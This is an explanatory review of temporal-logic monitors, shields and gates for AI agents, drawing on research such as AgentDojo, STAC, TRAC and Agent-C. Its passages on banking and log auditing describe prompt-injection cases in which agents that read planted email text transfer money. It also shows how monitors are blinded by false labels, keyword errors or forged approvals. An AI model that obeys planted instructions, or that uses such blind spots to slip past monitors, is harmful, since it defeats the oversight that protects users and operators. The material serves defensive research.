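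Training on robustness has drawbacks. Because the score is the lowest value in the run, improvements at other moments may earn nothing. If one requirement is in metres and another in degrees, the choice of units affects which one determines the score. A high average can also hide violations. A policy with a robustness of 2 in 90% of runs and −1 in the rest averages 1.7, so training would favour it over a policy that satisfies the formula in every run with a robustness of 0.1.

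### One policy for many formulas

Most of these methods train a separate policy for each formula. Jackermeier and Abate trained a single policy, DeepLTL, to follow formulas that were not used in training. For each automaton state, their program lists the paths that lead to an accepting loop and turns each path into a sequence of things to reach and things to avoid. For the patrol task, the sequence is "reach A while avoiding C, then reach B while avoiding C", repeated.

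The learner trains on random sequences, starting with short ones. It gets a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for doing something the sequence forbids, which also ends the attempt. Given a new formula, the program builds the automaton and picks the sequence with the highest value by the learner's own estimates. If the robot may go to a green or a yellow area but must never touch blue, it can choose yellow when blue lies on the way to green.

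The DeepLTL paper compares its method with two earlier ones, LTL2Action and GCRL-LTL, on 16 complex formulas, each decidable in finite time, after 15 million training steps per environment. LTL2Action uses formula progression. GCRL-LTL learns to reach one proposition at a time and combines these skills by searching the automaton. For each environment, the table averages the reported success rates over the formulas.

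| Environment | Formulas | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of letters | 5 | 62% | 94% | 99% |
| Robot among coloured zones | 6 | 62% | 87% | 93% |
| Plane with overlapping regions | 5 | 59% | 58% | 97% |

DeepLTL's success rate on single formulas ranged from 86% to 100%, and it usually needed fewer steps than the methods it was compared with. For formulas like G F blue ∧ G F green, the measure was completed rounds instead of successes. DeepLTL completed more rounds than GCRL-LTL on all six such tasks, for example 17.8 against 6.7 on a task in the grid of letters and 4.2 against 3.1 on a task in the coloured zones.

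Jackermeier and Abate discounted every step to get policies that finish quickly, accepting that this might slightly lower the chance of satisfying the formula. That trade-off is reasonable for reaching a goal, but less so for a rule that the robot must never break. The success rates also do not distinguish runs that entered a forbidden zone from runs that ran out of time. Because penalties come only after a forbidden act, this kind of training belongs in a simulator unless a shield is in place.

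## Translating requirements into formulas and events into propositions

Monitors, shields and learners all need a formula and a stream of propositions. A person has to turn an English requirement into the formula, and some component has to turn messages, database calls or camera images into the propositions. If either translation is wrong, the verdict can be wrong even if the monitor works correctly.

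### One sentence, four formulas

Suppose a shop instructs its ordering agent: "do not ship until payment is confirmed." Let s mean that the agent ships goods at this step, and c that the bank confirms a payment at this step. At least four formulas are plausible:

1. (¬s) W c: nothing ships before the first confirmation.
2. (¬s) U c: the same, and a confirmation must eventually come.
3. ((¬s) W c) ∧ G(s → X((¬s) W c)): after each shipment, the next one needs a new confirmation.
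4. G(s → c): goods ship only at a step where c is true.

Three short traces, each continued with empty steps, are enough to tell all four apart.

| Trace | Formula 1 | Formula 2 | Formula 3 | Formula 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {c}, {s} | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| Nothing ever happens | satisfied | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| {c}, {s}, {s} | satisfied | satisfied | violated | violated |

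Formula 2 makes the shop responsible for customers who never pay. Formula 1 lets one payment cover any number of shipments. Formula 3 prevents that, but it also rejects the trace {c}, {c}, {s}, {s}, where the customer paid twice in advance. No LTL formula can express "never more shipments than payments", because that requires counting without limit. Keeping a separate trace for each order avoids the problem.

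The choice of formula depends on the exact meaning of the propositions. If c is true only at the step when the payment is confirmed, formula 4 looks like a mistake, since it forbids shipping one step later. But "is confirmed" could also describe a lasting condition, with c true at every step while the payment stands. The first trace then becomes {c}, {c, s}, which satisfies formula 4, and formula 4 is the only one of the four that forbids shipping after the bank has reversed the payment, as in {c}, ∅, {s}. Someone who remembers that rules usually start with "always" might also write G((¬s) W c), which looks like a stricter version of formula 1 but is equivalent to formula 4.

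### How people misread LTL

In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied such errors after two of them attended a talk on robot planning where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the short introduction to LTL. The team first collected typical errors from 90 students in a logic course, then tested 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 later students who explained their reasoning aloud. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

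| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| LTL to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out a G. For example, some people write G(x → y) instead of G(x → G y) for "whenever x holds, y holds from then on". When reading formulas, half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 confused U with W, so they thought x U y can hold even if y never happens.

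Researchers made a subtler mistake with F. When asked to express that a red light (R) is on at exactly one step, in four answers they assumed that F refers to the first step at which the light is on. One of these answers was F(R ∧ X G ¬R). The trace {R}, ∅, {R}, followed by empty steps, satisfies this formula although the light comes on twice, because F can refer to the last step at which the light is on. A correct formula is (¬R) U (R ∧ X G ¬R).

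Greenman and colleagues make a slip of this kind themselves when they describe (G R) U ¬R, a frequent wrong answer in their study, as unsatisfiable. Every trace on which the light is off at step 0 satisfies it, because the left-hand side of U then does not have to hold at any step.

The participants worked on short, abstract formulas without software to show them what the formulas implied, and most were students in one course. People who use LTL at work have better tools but also deal with longer formulas.

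### How well language models write formulas

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a review of 38 studies, reported that only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal language had the intended meaning. Both figures come from a single benchmark, introduced in *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024), and are not an average over the 38 studies. Models had to describe planning problems in PDDL rather than LTL. PDDL is a language for specifying the objects, starting situation and goal for a planning program.

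GPT-4o scored the lower figure without extra training, and Gemma 2 27B scored the upper one after training on the task. Of GPT-4o's descriptions, 96.1% were grammatical and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but usually not the problem in the text. Many errors occurred because the models added type declarations, which are common in published PDDL but were not part of the prompt's version of the language.

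Newer models do better on LTL itself. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, ran each requirement five times per model, and graded the 450 formulas by hand. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated 1,475 random formulas, described each in four English sentences, and used software to check whether a model's translation was equivalent to the original formula.

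| Test | Model | Correct at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb and Ochoa, real requirements | GPT 5.2 | 83% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% |
| | GPT 5-mini | 63% |
| Bayat and colleagues, random formulas | Claude Opus 4.7 | 68% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 63% |
| Bayat and colleagues, robot instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% |

The two sets of scores are not comparable. Random formulas can be far more convoluted than anything a company would write, with up to nine levels of nested temporal operators, and accuracy fell as the formulas grew. The English sentences also caused errors. Language models had paraphrased most of them, and Bayat and colleagues rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases after inspecting the ones that every tested model got wrong, which raised the average score by about 9 percentage points. Developers have released newer models since both tests, so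 the scores are probably a lower bound on what is possible now.

Short requirements can still be hard. One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements allows a manual override of an automatic mode except under two special conditions, and only 17% of first attempts were right. Let a mean that the automatic mode is active, e and h that the special conditions hold, and p that the system permits an override. GPT 5-mini wrote

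G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

This formula requires the system to permit an override under normal conditions. Under the special conditions its left-hand side is false, so it requires nothing, and a system that always permits an override satisfies it. The formula omits the prohibition, G((e ∨ h) → ¬p). A monitor for the model's formula would therefore never report a system that permits an override under the special conditions, which is the one thing the requirement forbids. Newcomb and Ochoa counted 23 formulas that could be true even though the system broke the requirement, and 32 that left out part of it.

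A formula can also be stricter than the requirement it translates. In an example from *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o produced a formula that required an output to be set immediately on entering a mode, which the requirement did not demand.

Using a system's own propositions is even harder for models, but it is necessary because a monitor cannot evaluate a proposition that no component reports. *GinSign* (2025) reports that an earlier program, Lang2LTL, got the operators right in 100% of cases in three simulated settings, but scored between 39% and 74% when the propositions also had to be right. GinSign itself, which matches phrases to the names that the system defines, scored 93% to 98%. In the tests of *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o produced an equivalent formula in only 8.3% of cases, mostly because it used names that did not match the given context or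 invented new ones.

Companies that want to keep their requirements in-house may prefer a small model that runs on their own computers. *LTLGuard* (2026) restricts such models to grammatically valid formulas and shows them translations of similar requirements. This raised Mistral-7B's share of correct formulas from 7.1% to 40.0%, which is still too low to use the formulas without review.

### Checking a translation

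The simplest check is to ask the person who wrote the requirement about particular traces. The shop's manager can say whether {c}, {s}, {s} is acceptable without knowing logic. In *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, Cohen and Peled had GPT-4 produce such examples. It translated 28 of 30 sentences correctly into LTL with past operators. For each sentence, it also wrote three traces meant to satisfy the sentence and three meant to violate it. Of these, 78 of the 90 satisfying traces and 85 of the 90 violating ones were right. For the two mistranslated sentences, five of the six traces checked in the study were right, so examples can expose an error even when the same model writes both the formula and the examples.

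Cohen and Peled then let the model test 15 finished monitors on its own traces. It judged 11 correctly and wrongly rejected the other four. Rejecting a working monitor wastes time but doesn't reduce safety, though 15 cases are too few to rule out that the model would also accept a faulty one.

Bayat and colleagues use fixed rules to translate the formula back into English, the direction in which people make fewer mistakes, and ask the user to confirm the result. But the rules turn φ U ψ into "φ holds until ψ holds", and English "until" is ambiguous about whether ψ has to happen. A manager who confirms "no shipping until payment" could mean formula 1 or formula 2.

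Another approach compares the new formula with existing rules. A *language-inclusion check* tests whether every trace that satisfies the new formula φ also satisfies a given rule ψ, and returns a counterexample if not. In *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, Li, Tian and Zhong (2025) pass the counterexample to a language model, which revises the formula until the check succeeds. On 50 driving instructions, 98% of the first drafts violated the safety rule. The procedure produced a final formula for 36 of the instructions. Li and colleagues report that none of these formulas violated the rule and that 88% matched the meaning of the instruction.

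Inclusion alone is weak evidence that a formula has the intended meaning, since a formula that no trace satisfies passes every such check. In Li and colleagues' main example, the instruction begins "go straight for 200 meters". The first draft contains F g, where g means that the car does so. The final version replaces this with F g ∨ G ¬g, which is always true, so the car no longer has to drive that stretch.

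The safety rule in this example is doubtful. It has the form "if the car always makes its turns in a certain order, then at every step it drives straight for a kilometre and arrives". A car that never turns, never drives that kilometre and never arrives violates this rule but can satisfy the final formula, so the final formula as printed does not pass the check. The error may be in the printing or in the conversion to automata. Either way, the reliability of a reported 0% violation rate depends on these steps.

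*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical guarantee on how often the translation is correct. The program builds the formula through a series of questions to a language model and uses *conformal prediction* to determine when to accept an answer. This technique uses examples with known answers to calculate how confident the model must be for a chosen success rate. When the model is not confident enough, the program passes the question to a second model and then, if necessary, to the user. Sundarsingh and colleagues report that the method reaches the chosen rate on new instructions while keeping questions to the user to a minimum.

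Guarantees of this kind apply to instructions that resemble the calibration examples. They also hold only on average, so a company that translates 100 rules with a 95% success rate should expect about five wrong formulas and will not know which ones.

### The labelling function

At every step of the run, a *labelling function* L maps the raw event e to the set L(e) of atomic propositions that are true of it. If the events are e₀, e₁, e₂, …, the monitor receives only the trace L(e₀), L(e₁), L(e₂), …. L may be a single line of code for a database call, but for a chat message or a camera image it is usually a trained model that sometimes makes mistakes.

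The harm from a labelling error depends on what the monitor stores. For the customer-service rule G(a → O v), the monitor stores one bit, the value of O v, which stays true once it becomes true. If a customer writes "I already verified yesterday" and the labelling function wrongly labels the message v, the monitor will accept every later a, even if the customer never verifies.

| Step | What happens | Label | Stored O v | Verdict on the read |
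|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Customer requests a refund | {r} | no | – |
| 1 | Customer claims to be verified | {v}, should be ∅ | yes | – |
| 2 | Agent reads the account | {a} | yes | allowed, should be a violation |
| 3 | Agent reads it again | {a} | yes | allowed, should be a violation |

One wrong label has made the monitor blind for the rest of the conversation. Other errors have different effects:

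- If the function misses a real verification, the monitor reports the next read as a violation. This verdict is final.
- If it reports a read that did not happen before the customer is verified, the result is the same permanent false alarm.
- If it misses a real read, only that read escapes, and the monitor still catches the next one.

Even a low error rate adds up over a conversation. If the function wrongly reports v at 1% of steps, independently of one another, an unverified conversation of 50 steps has about a 40% chance of containing at least one false verification, even though 99% of labels are correct. The company should therefore take v from the records of the service that checks identities rather than infer it from the chat, though auditors who use language models as labellers often have no such record.

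For the refund rule G(r → F p), errors don't last as long but are just as invisible. Wrongly marking p as true closes every open request, so a monitor with a deadline will not report that the customer is still waiting. Wrongly marking r as true opens a request that nobody made, and the next answer closes it.

### Degrees of belief

A camera system may be 60% sure that it has detected a pedestrian, but an ordinary monitor needs a yes or a no. Herd, Kelly and Stolle, in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, replace true and false with *opinions*. An opinion consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1, together with a base rate, the probability one would assume without evidence. Given m observations for a statement and n against it, the opinion is

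b = m / (m + n + 2), d = n / (m + n + 2), u = 2 / (m + n + 2)

where 2 is the usual weight for prior ignorance. Without any observations, u is 1. With 50 observations on each side, b and d are both 0.49 and u is 0.02. At a base rate of 0.5, both cases imply a probability of 50%, but the first expresses ignorance and the second conflicting evidence.

Subjective LTL has X, F and G but no "until" yet. To evaluate G φ, the monitor combines the opinions on φ from successive steps, using a method the user chooses, such as adding up the evidence or averaging it. It then compares the result with thresholds. For example, it might report a violation when disbelief d is at least 0.5 and uncertainty u is small.

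Suppose a robot must always keep its distance from people, and each of ten camera images counts as one observation. Nine show enough distance and one does not. Adding up the evidence gives b = 0.75, d = 0.08 and u = 0.17, so the monitor reports no violation. This is correct if the tenth image was a sensor error, but if the robot did come too close even once, the monitor has missed a violation of an "always" rule.

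Herd and colleagues leave open which of these they intend. In their equations, the threshold for a violation applies to the accumulated evidence, which can hide a single real violation. In their explanation, it applies to the opinion at the current step, so one confident mistake is again final. The first reading suits statements about a lasting fact, such as "there is an obstacle ahead". The second is safer for a forbidden act that happens once, such as reading an account.

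### Can harm be specified at all?

The most ambitious plans for formal methods in AI depend on both translations. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that developers of powerful systems provide a mathematical model of the world, a formal specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification in the model. Its main argument is that tests cover only the situations somebody thought of, whereas a proof covers every situation in the model.

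Andrew Dickson argued in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs concern symbols, not the physical world. For threats that involve people, biology or whole societies, Dickson expected proofs to provide, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behavior.

The requirement "the system never harms anyone" is easy to write as G ¬h, where h means that the system harms someone. The hard part is defining the labelling function for h, which would have to recognise harm in any situation, including harm that appears years later. A proof of G ¬h would show only that events labelled as harm never occur.

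The proposal already addresses part of this criticism. Its guarantees are explicitly relative to the world model, which can be conservative and include more outcomes than are really possible, as a shield's model does. It also describes specifications ranging from narrow ones to a complete account of what people want, and not every use requires the complete account. This answer is convincing for a water tank or a robot in a known building, where engineers can list the dangerous states, but much weaker for a general-purpose assistant, because nobody has a comparable list for conversations.

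A 2026 robot experiment by Bayat and colleagues, including Alessandro Abate, who co-authored the 2024 proposal, has the same three parts on a small scale. The world model is a map with coloured regions, the specification is an LTL formula, and an algorithm constructs a controller that provably satisfies the formula. The algorithm found a controller for 97.27% of the correctly translated instructions that the software supports, and all of these controllers satisfied their formulas. Translation failed far more often, with the language model translating only 48% of the instructions correctly.

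In 2026, Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks carried out by agents built on language models. One of the open problems they list is how to translate a requirement so that its meaning is provably preserved.

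## Auditing the logs of language-model agents

An agent built on a language model acts by calling tools, which are functions its operator lets it use, such as reading a mailbox or transferring money. The operator's software carries out each call and can record the tool's name, the arguments and the result. This record lists separate events in order, so a labelling function can turn it into a trace, often using only the tool names. The text of an agent's messages is harder to check because a model may word the same answer differently each time. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) therefore tests the sequence of tool calls and messages between agents instead of the wording, so the tests still work after the operator switches to another model.

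An auditor often can't tell from a single tool call whether an agent did something harmful. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) compare two runs of a banking agent from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. In both runs the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run it pays a supplier whose account number appears in the transaction history, while in the other it pays an account that appears only in the text of an email. An auditor who saw only the transfer couldn't tell the runs apart, because they differ in what the agent had found out before it paid. STAC is a collection of 483 recorded attacks of this kind, in which calls that each look harmless are harmful together.

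### Asking a language model to judge the log

The simplest way to audit a log is to give it to a language model together with the rules and ask which steps broke them. AI companies already do something similar with their internal agents. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, separate models review transcripts of the agents' actions and flag suspicious ones for human reviewers. A model acting as judge needs no formulas and can look for things that are hard to formalise, such as deception. To measure how reliable such judges are, Apollo Research inserted known failures into real coding sessions and built a test set of 2,904 logs.

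Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, tested whether judges can apply rules about the order of events. They compared them with their own method, TRAC, in which the language model only labels events:

1. At each step, a language model decides which propositions are true of the latest action.
2. Formula progression rewrites each rule into what the rest of the log must satisfy.
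3. If a rule becomes "false", TRAC reports a violation and lists the steps at which the formula changed, so a person can see how it came about.

In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) argued for a similar division of labour, in which language models help write specifications and predict events but a formal monitor gives the verdict.

The logs came from language-model agents in three simulated environments. The agents had been told the rules but did not always follow them.

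| Environment | Task | Rules | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPC-Trucks | Deliver 20 packages with one truck | 27 | Deliver package 2 before package 1 |
| TextWorld | Prepare a meal in a text game | 4 | After taking an item, examine it at the next step |
| ScienceWorld | Measure a temperature in a simulated house | 5 | Never look around twice in a row |

Some judges received only the log and the rules in English. A second group also received one to three examples of compliance or violation for each rule, and a third received those examples plus a correct list of the propositions true at every step. The models ranged from the small Qwen 2.5 7B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

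Alamdari and colleagues computed each auditor's F1 score over 40 runs. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of violations found. An auditor that finds 8 of 10 violations but also raises 8 false alarms scores about 0.62, and a perfect auditor scores 1. TRAC scored highest in all three environments. Even with a small model as the labeller, it scored higher than the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges correct propositions did not reliably improve their scores, which suggests that they struggled mainly with the order of events rather than with recognising each event.

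In ScienceWorld, every tested model labelled 98% or 99% of propositions correctly. In TextWorld, Qwen labelled 87% correctly and the others at least 98%. In IPC-Trucks, all of them scored between 77% and 79%. Much larger models beat Qwen there by only one or two percentage points, so the low accuracy may be due to the wording of the propositions or the prompt.

The comparison favours TRAC in one respect, because Alamdari and colleagues used TRAC's own output on perfect labels as the correct answer. TRAC can therefore lose points only through labelling errors, while a judge also loses points if its reading of an English rule differs from the formula.

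Once a rule has become "false" it stays false, so an auditor who wants to count repeated violations has to restart it. The version of TRAC in these audits restarts a rule after "violated" and also after "satisfied", which can produce false violations. For example, the customer-service rule (¬a) W v forbids a read (a) before the agent verifies the customer (v). On the trace {r}, {v}, {a}, {p}, the rule becomes "true" at step 1, when the agent verifies the customer. The restarted rule then treats the read at step 2 as a violation, because v is true only at the moment of verification. This doesn't happen if v describes a lasting condition, as "package 2 has been delivered" does in IPC-Trucks. When propositions describe single events, an auditor can avoid this error by restarting such rules only after violations.

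### Long gaps and many rules

To find out why judges fail, Alamdari and colleagues gave models artificial logs in which labelling is trivial. A typical step mentions a red oval with the number 19 next to a deer. Colours, shapes and animals were random, so a model could not use knowledge of the real world to guess what came next. The simple rule was F(A ∧ X F B), which means that A happens and B happens at some later step. The complex rule branched four times, and any of 16 sequences of events could satisfy it. Each model only had to say whether the complete log satisfied the rule. Half of the logs did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

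| What grew | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the relevant events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | Small models declined from a gap of about 10 and ended near chance, frontier models stayed accurate | Frontier models declined too |
| Number of rules to check at once, from 1 to 20 | Small models declined markedly | Frontier models declined too |
| Number of objects described at each step | Small models declined, frontier models did not | Frontier models declined too |

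A monitor for the simple rule needs three states, "waiting for A", "waiting for B" and "satisfied", whether B follows A after one step or a thousand. Twenty rules need twenty such monitors. Neither more precise English nor adding the LTL formula to the prompt reliably helped the models.

The experiment does not fully separate these causes. The logs became longer as the gap grew, so some of the decline may be due to length. In the test with several complex rules, the typical gap also changed, from about 23 steps with one rule to 117 with five and 40 with twenty. The models had to answer without running code, but a present-day agent could write a short program that searches the log for A and then B. Such a program would itself be a monitor, and its verdict would depend on whether the model had translated the rule correctly. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the judges'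 disadvantage may now be smaller on logs this short and rules this simple.

### Predicting the next violation

An audit comes too late to prevent anything, so Alamdari and colleagues also built a version of TRAC that works during the run. Before each action, it samples several possible continuations from the agent's model and calculates in what share of them a rule is broken within the next three steps. If this share exceeds a threshold, TRAC intervenes in one of three ways:

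- *Resampling:* it draws five candidate outputs and takes the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- *Reminding:* it adds what remains of the endangered rule to the prompt, in English, and tells the model to check its answer.
- *Switching:* it takes the next action from a copy of the model whose prompt contains the rules but not the task.

For every combination of model and environment, at least one of the three methods reduced violations in 40 runs per method, and the agents achieved about as much of their tasks as before. The best method varied, so an operator would have to test which one suits a particular agent. Some violations remained. One reason may be that the sampled continuations include the model's next three actions but not the tool results that would come between them, and those results may lead it to break a rule. Alamdari and colleagues chose models capable enough for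 the tasks that still broke rules fairly often, so the benefit for a more careful agent would be smaller.

### Rules with data and clock times

LTL has no variables. A bank that requires an approval for each payee would need separate propositions for every payee, and it cannot list all future payees in advance. *Metric first-order temporal logic* (MFOTL) adds variables, the phrases "for all" and "there is", and time limits on the operators. The bank's rule becomes

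G ∀p (transfer(p) → O[0, 24] approved(p))

which means that whenever the agent transfers money to a payee p, somebody approved that same payee at most 24 hours earlier. O[0, 24] φ is true at a step if φ is true at that step or was true at an earlier step no more than 24 hours before. Each step therefore needs a clock reading as well as its events. The rule is a safety property, since a transfer without a recent approval violates it at once and for good. A monitor only has to store which payees were approved in the last 24 hours, and when.

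Kekatos and colleagues demonstrated a rule of this form on a short log they wrote themselves. The rule allows the agent to export a file only if consent for that file is at most 24 hours old.

| Hour | Event | Age of the latest consent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Consent | – | – |
| 12 | Export | 12 hours | allowed |
| 48 | Export | 48 hours | violation |
| 50 | New consent | – | – |
| 60 | Export | 10 hours | allowed |

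The three exports differ only in the time since the last consent, which determines the verdict. Another rule limits how often an agent may operate a device, and a third use within six hours violates it. An existing program, MonPoly, evaluated all these formulas without modification.

### Five rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues then applied MFOTL to runs that other researchers had recorded. They wrote five general rules, one for each type of risky action: deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing a device or its settings. Each rule requires an approval earlier in the run. The labelling function recognised actions and approvals by keywords in tool names.

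| Recorded runs | Runs with at least one alarm |
|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| Unsafe records in R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| Safe records in R-Judge | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

R-Judge is a collection of agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Many of its unsafe records contain misinformation or bad advice, which no rule about tool calls can detect.

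A false-alarm rate of 29.3% on ordinary runs is far too high for a system that stops the agent at every alarm. If one run in 1,000 contained a successful attack, then among 10,000 runs the rules would flag about 7 of the 10 attacks and about 2,900 harmless runs, so only one alarm in about 420 would be real. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, though at that ratio even the review would be a lot of work. The worst case was the banking tasks, where the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of ordinary runs, because banking agents routinely move money.

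The monitor itself was not at fault. Three other monitors, one of them with a machine-checked proof of its algorithm, flagged exactly the same 347 STAC chains. The problem was that the logs hardly ever contain an approval. If "approved" is never true, then

G(risky → O approved) is equivalent to G ¬risky

and the rule forbids every risky action, whatever came before it. A list of forbidden keywords would have given the same verdicts without any temporal logic.

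AgentDojo's logs cannot contain approvals, because the user sends one message with the task and the agent then works alone. Users in STAC can reply, but only three of the 483 chains contain clear permission before the harmful step. Kekatos and colleagues also examined τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail tasks in which the agent must obtain the user's confirmation before it changes anything. The user gave permission before such a change in 1,039 of 1,980 runs. Agent logs can therefore contain approvals if the agent has to ask for them. But τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so it cannot be used to measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

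Labelling errors also lowered the detection rate. The list of approval keywords originally included "ack", for "acknowledge", which also occurs in the name of the messaging service Slack. The labelling function therefore recorded an approval whenever an agent invited a user to Slack or removed one, and that label stopped all five rules from flagging anything for the rest of the run. Correcting this error and a smaller one of the same kind raised detection on the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

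### What the log has to record

The rules worked better where the logs contained the history they needed. Although AgentDojo's banking logs have no approvals, they do record earlier payments. Kekatos and colleagues therefore replaced the general rule on moving money with

G ∀p (transfer(p) → O known(p))

where known(p) means that the payee p appears in the account data the agent has looked up. This rule allows the payment to the supplier in the earlier example and flags the payment to the account from the email. On GPT-4o's runs, false alarms fell from 11 to 6 of 25 ordinary runs, while detection fell only from 79.2% to 70.0% of successful attacks. Twenty-five runs are few, but the result held up across the other models in AgentDojo. Among 700 ordinary banking runs, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. It could not have added any, because every transfer it flags is one that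 the general rule flags as well.

None of the three attack collections records clock times, so nobody can use them to test a rule with a 24-hour limit. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every entry in an agent's log.

| Fields | What they make it possible to check |
|---|---|
| Time | Whether an approval is recent enough |
| Actor, tool, action, object, recipient | Who did what, to which file or payee |
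| Approval number | Whether an approval covers this particular action |
| Session number | Whether a contact was already known before this session |
| Source, trust level | Where a piece of data came from |
| State before, state after | What the action changed |

The software that runs the agent has this information at the moment of each call, so recording it takes little extra work. But the approval field is useful only if the agent has to stop and ask somebody for approval, because otherwise the field stays empty.

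The fields for source and trust level matter because an agent's log includes text from emails and web pages, and the people who write that text may lie to make a forbidden action look permitted. A rule that accepts such text as evidence gives the same verdicts as one that checks its origin when the logs contain no false text, so only adversarial tests can show which rule is safe to use.

### Agents without a shared clock

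When several agents work together, there may be no single log with a reliable order. Each agent keeps its own record and messages take time to arrive, so one agent may not yet have information about an event that another has already recorded. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) evaluates rules on the information that could have reached an agent by the time it made a decision.

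In Bollig's main example, one agent tests a change to a program, another checks it for security problems, and a third, the Committer, decides whether to merge it. The rule for the tests is

@TestRunner((¬failed ∧ ¬pending) S passed)

The operator S means "since". The formula φ S ψ is true if ψ is true now or was at some earlier step, and φ has been true at every step after that. @TestRunner evaluates the formula in brackets at the latest event of the testing agent that the Committer can know about, either directly or through other agents. The rule requires that the tests passed and that, as far as the Committer can know, they have neither failed nor restarted since. Another condition requires the result to be for the version being merged, so that a result for an old version cannot justify merging a new one.

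The monitor needs no common clock. Each agent counts its own events and keeps a table about the other agents. For each of them, the table records the highest event count the agent knows of and the truth values of the formulas at that event. The agent attaches its table to every message, and the recipient copies the entries that are newer than its own. An old message that arrives late can't overwrite newer entries because its counts are lower. In the following run, the tests pass at first, but a later test fails.

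| Moment | Events of the testing agent | Events the Committer knows of | Rule, as the Committer evaluates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test result arrives | 3 | 3 | true |
| A later test fails, and the testing agent sends a message | 5 | 3 | true |
| The Committer decides | 5 | 3 | true, so it merges |
| The message about the failure arrives | 5 | 5 | false |

An auditor who sorted all events by time would find the failure before the merge and conclude that the Committer had broken the rule. Under causal past logic, the Committer did not break the rule, because it could not have known about the failure. The faulty change is still in the program, so a company that wants to prevent such merges must also require the Committer to wait until testing has finished.

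Bollig proved that each agent's monitor always computes the value given by the definition, and checked the central argument with the proof assistant Lean. For the rule on merging, the monitor took less than 0.1 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. The tables grow with the number of agents. In a test with a different formula, they took 1.1 kilobytes per message for two agents and 17 kilobytes for 32 agents.

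Bollig also asked a coding agent running gpt-6-astra to write such rules from short English descriptions. In all six attempts, the final rule gave the right result on every test case. In one attempt, the model first put S outside the @ operator, which made the formula refer to the history of the wrong agent. The model found the mistake with tests it had written.

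## Blocking forbidden actions by language-model agents

A gate checks each tool call before the operator's software carries it out and blocks any call that would break a rule, whereas an auditor finds a violation only after the agent has committed it. Kekatos and colleagues note that the defences supplied with agents mostly test a single call or prompt. Such a test can stop a transfer above a certain amount, but to enforce a rule like "authenticate the customer before reading an order", the gate must also consider what the agent has already done. Schneider's argument implies that a gate that can only block calls enforces at most safety properties, so designers have had to find other ways to handle rules that require an action.

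### How Agent-C checks a call

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) describes a gate called Agent-C. For each step of a run, Agent-C records the tool, its arguments and output, and any facts the rules need from the company's database. Developers write the rules with five predicates, which they can combine with "and", "or" and "not".

| Predicate | Requirement |
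|---|---|
| Forall(A, c) | Every call to tool A meets condition c |
| Before(A, c, B, d) | Every call to A that meets c comes after a call to B that meets d |
| After(A, c, B, d) | Every call to A that meets c has a later call to B that meets d |
| Exists(A, c) | Some call to A meets c |
| Seq(A, c, B, d) | Some call to A that meets c has a later call to B that meets d |

Forall and Before express safety properties. The other three require the agent to make some call, which it can usually still make while the run continues. The language has no operator for "at the next step".

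The retail tasks in τ-bench, the benchmark of customer-service conversations, come with a rule that the agent must identify the customer before doing anything else. In Agent-C's language, the part about reading orders is a Before rule. Its last condition requires that the lookup found a customer and that this customer owns the order. Agent-C enforces it in four steps:

1. *Translate the rule.* First-order logic replaces the temporal operators with variables for steps. Slightly simplified, the rule becomes ∀t (tool(t) = read → ∃t′ (t′ < t ∧ tool(t′) = identify ∧ output(t′) = owner(order(t)))).
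2. *Add the history.* Each past step and the proposed call become facts, such as "at step 0 the tool was *read* and the order was W8855135".
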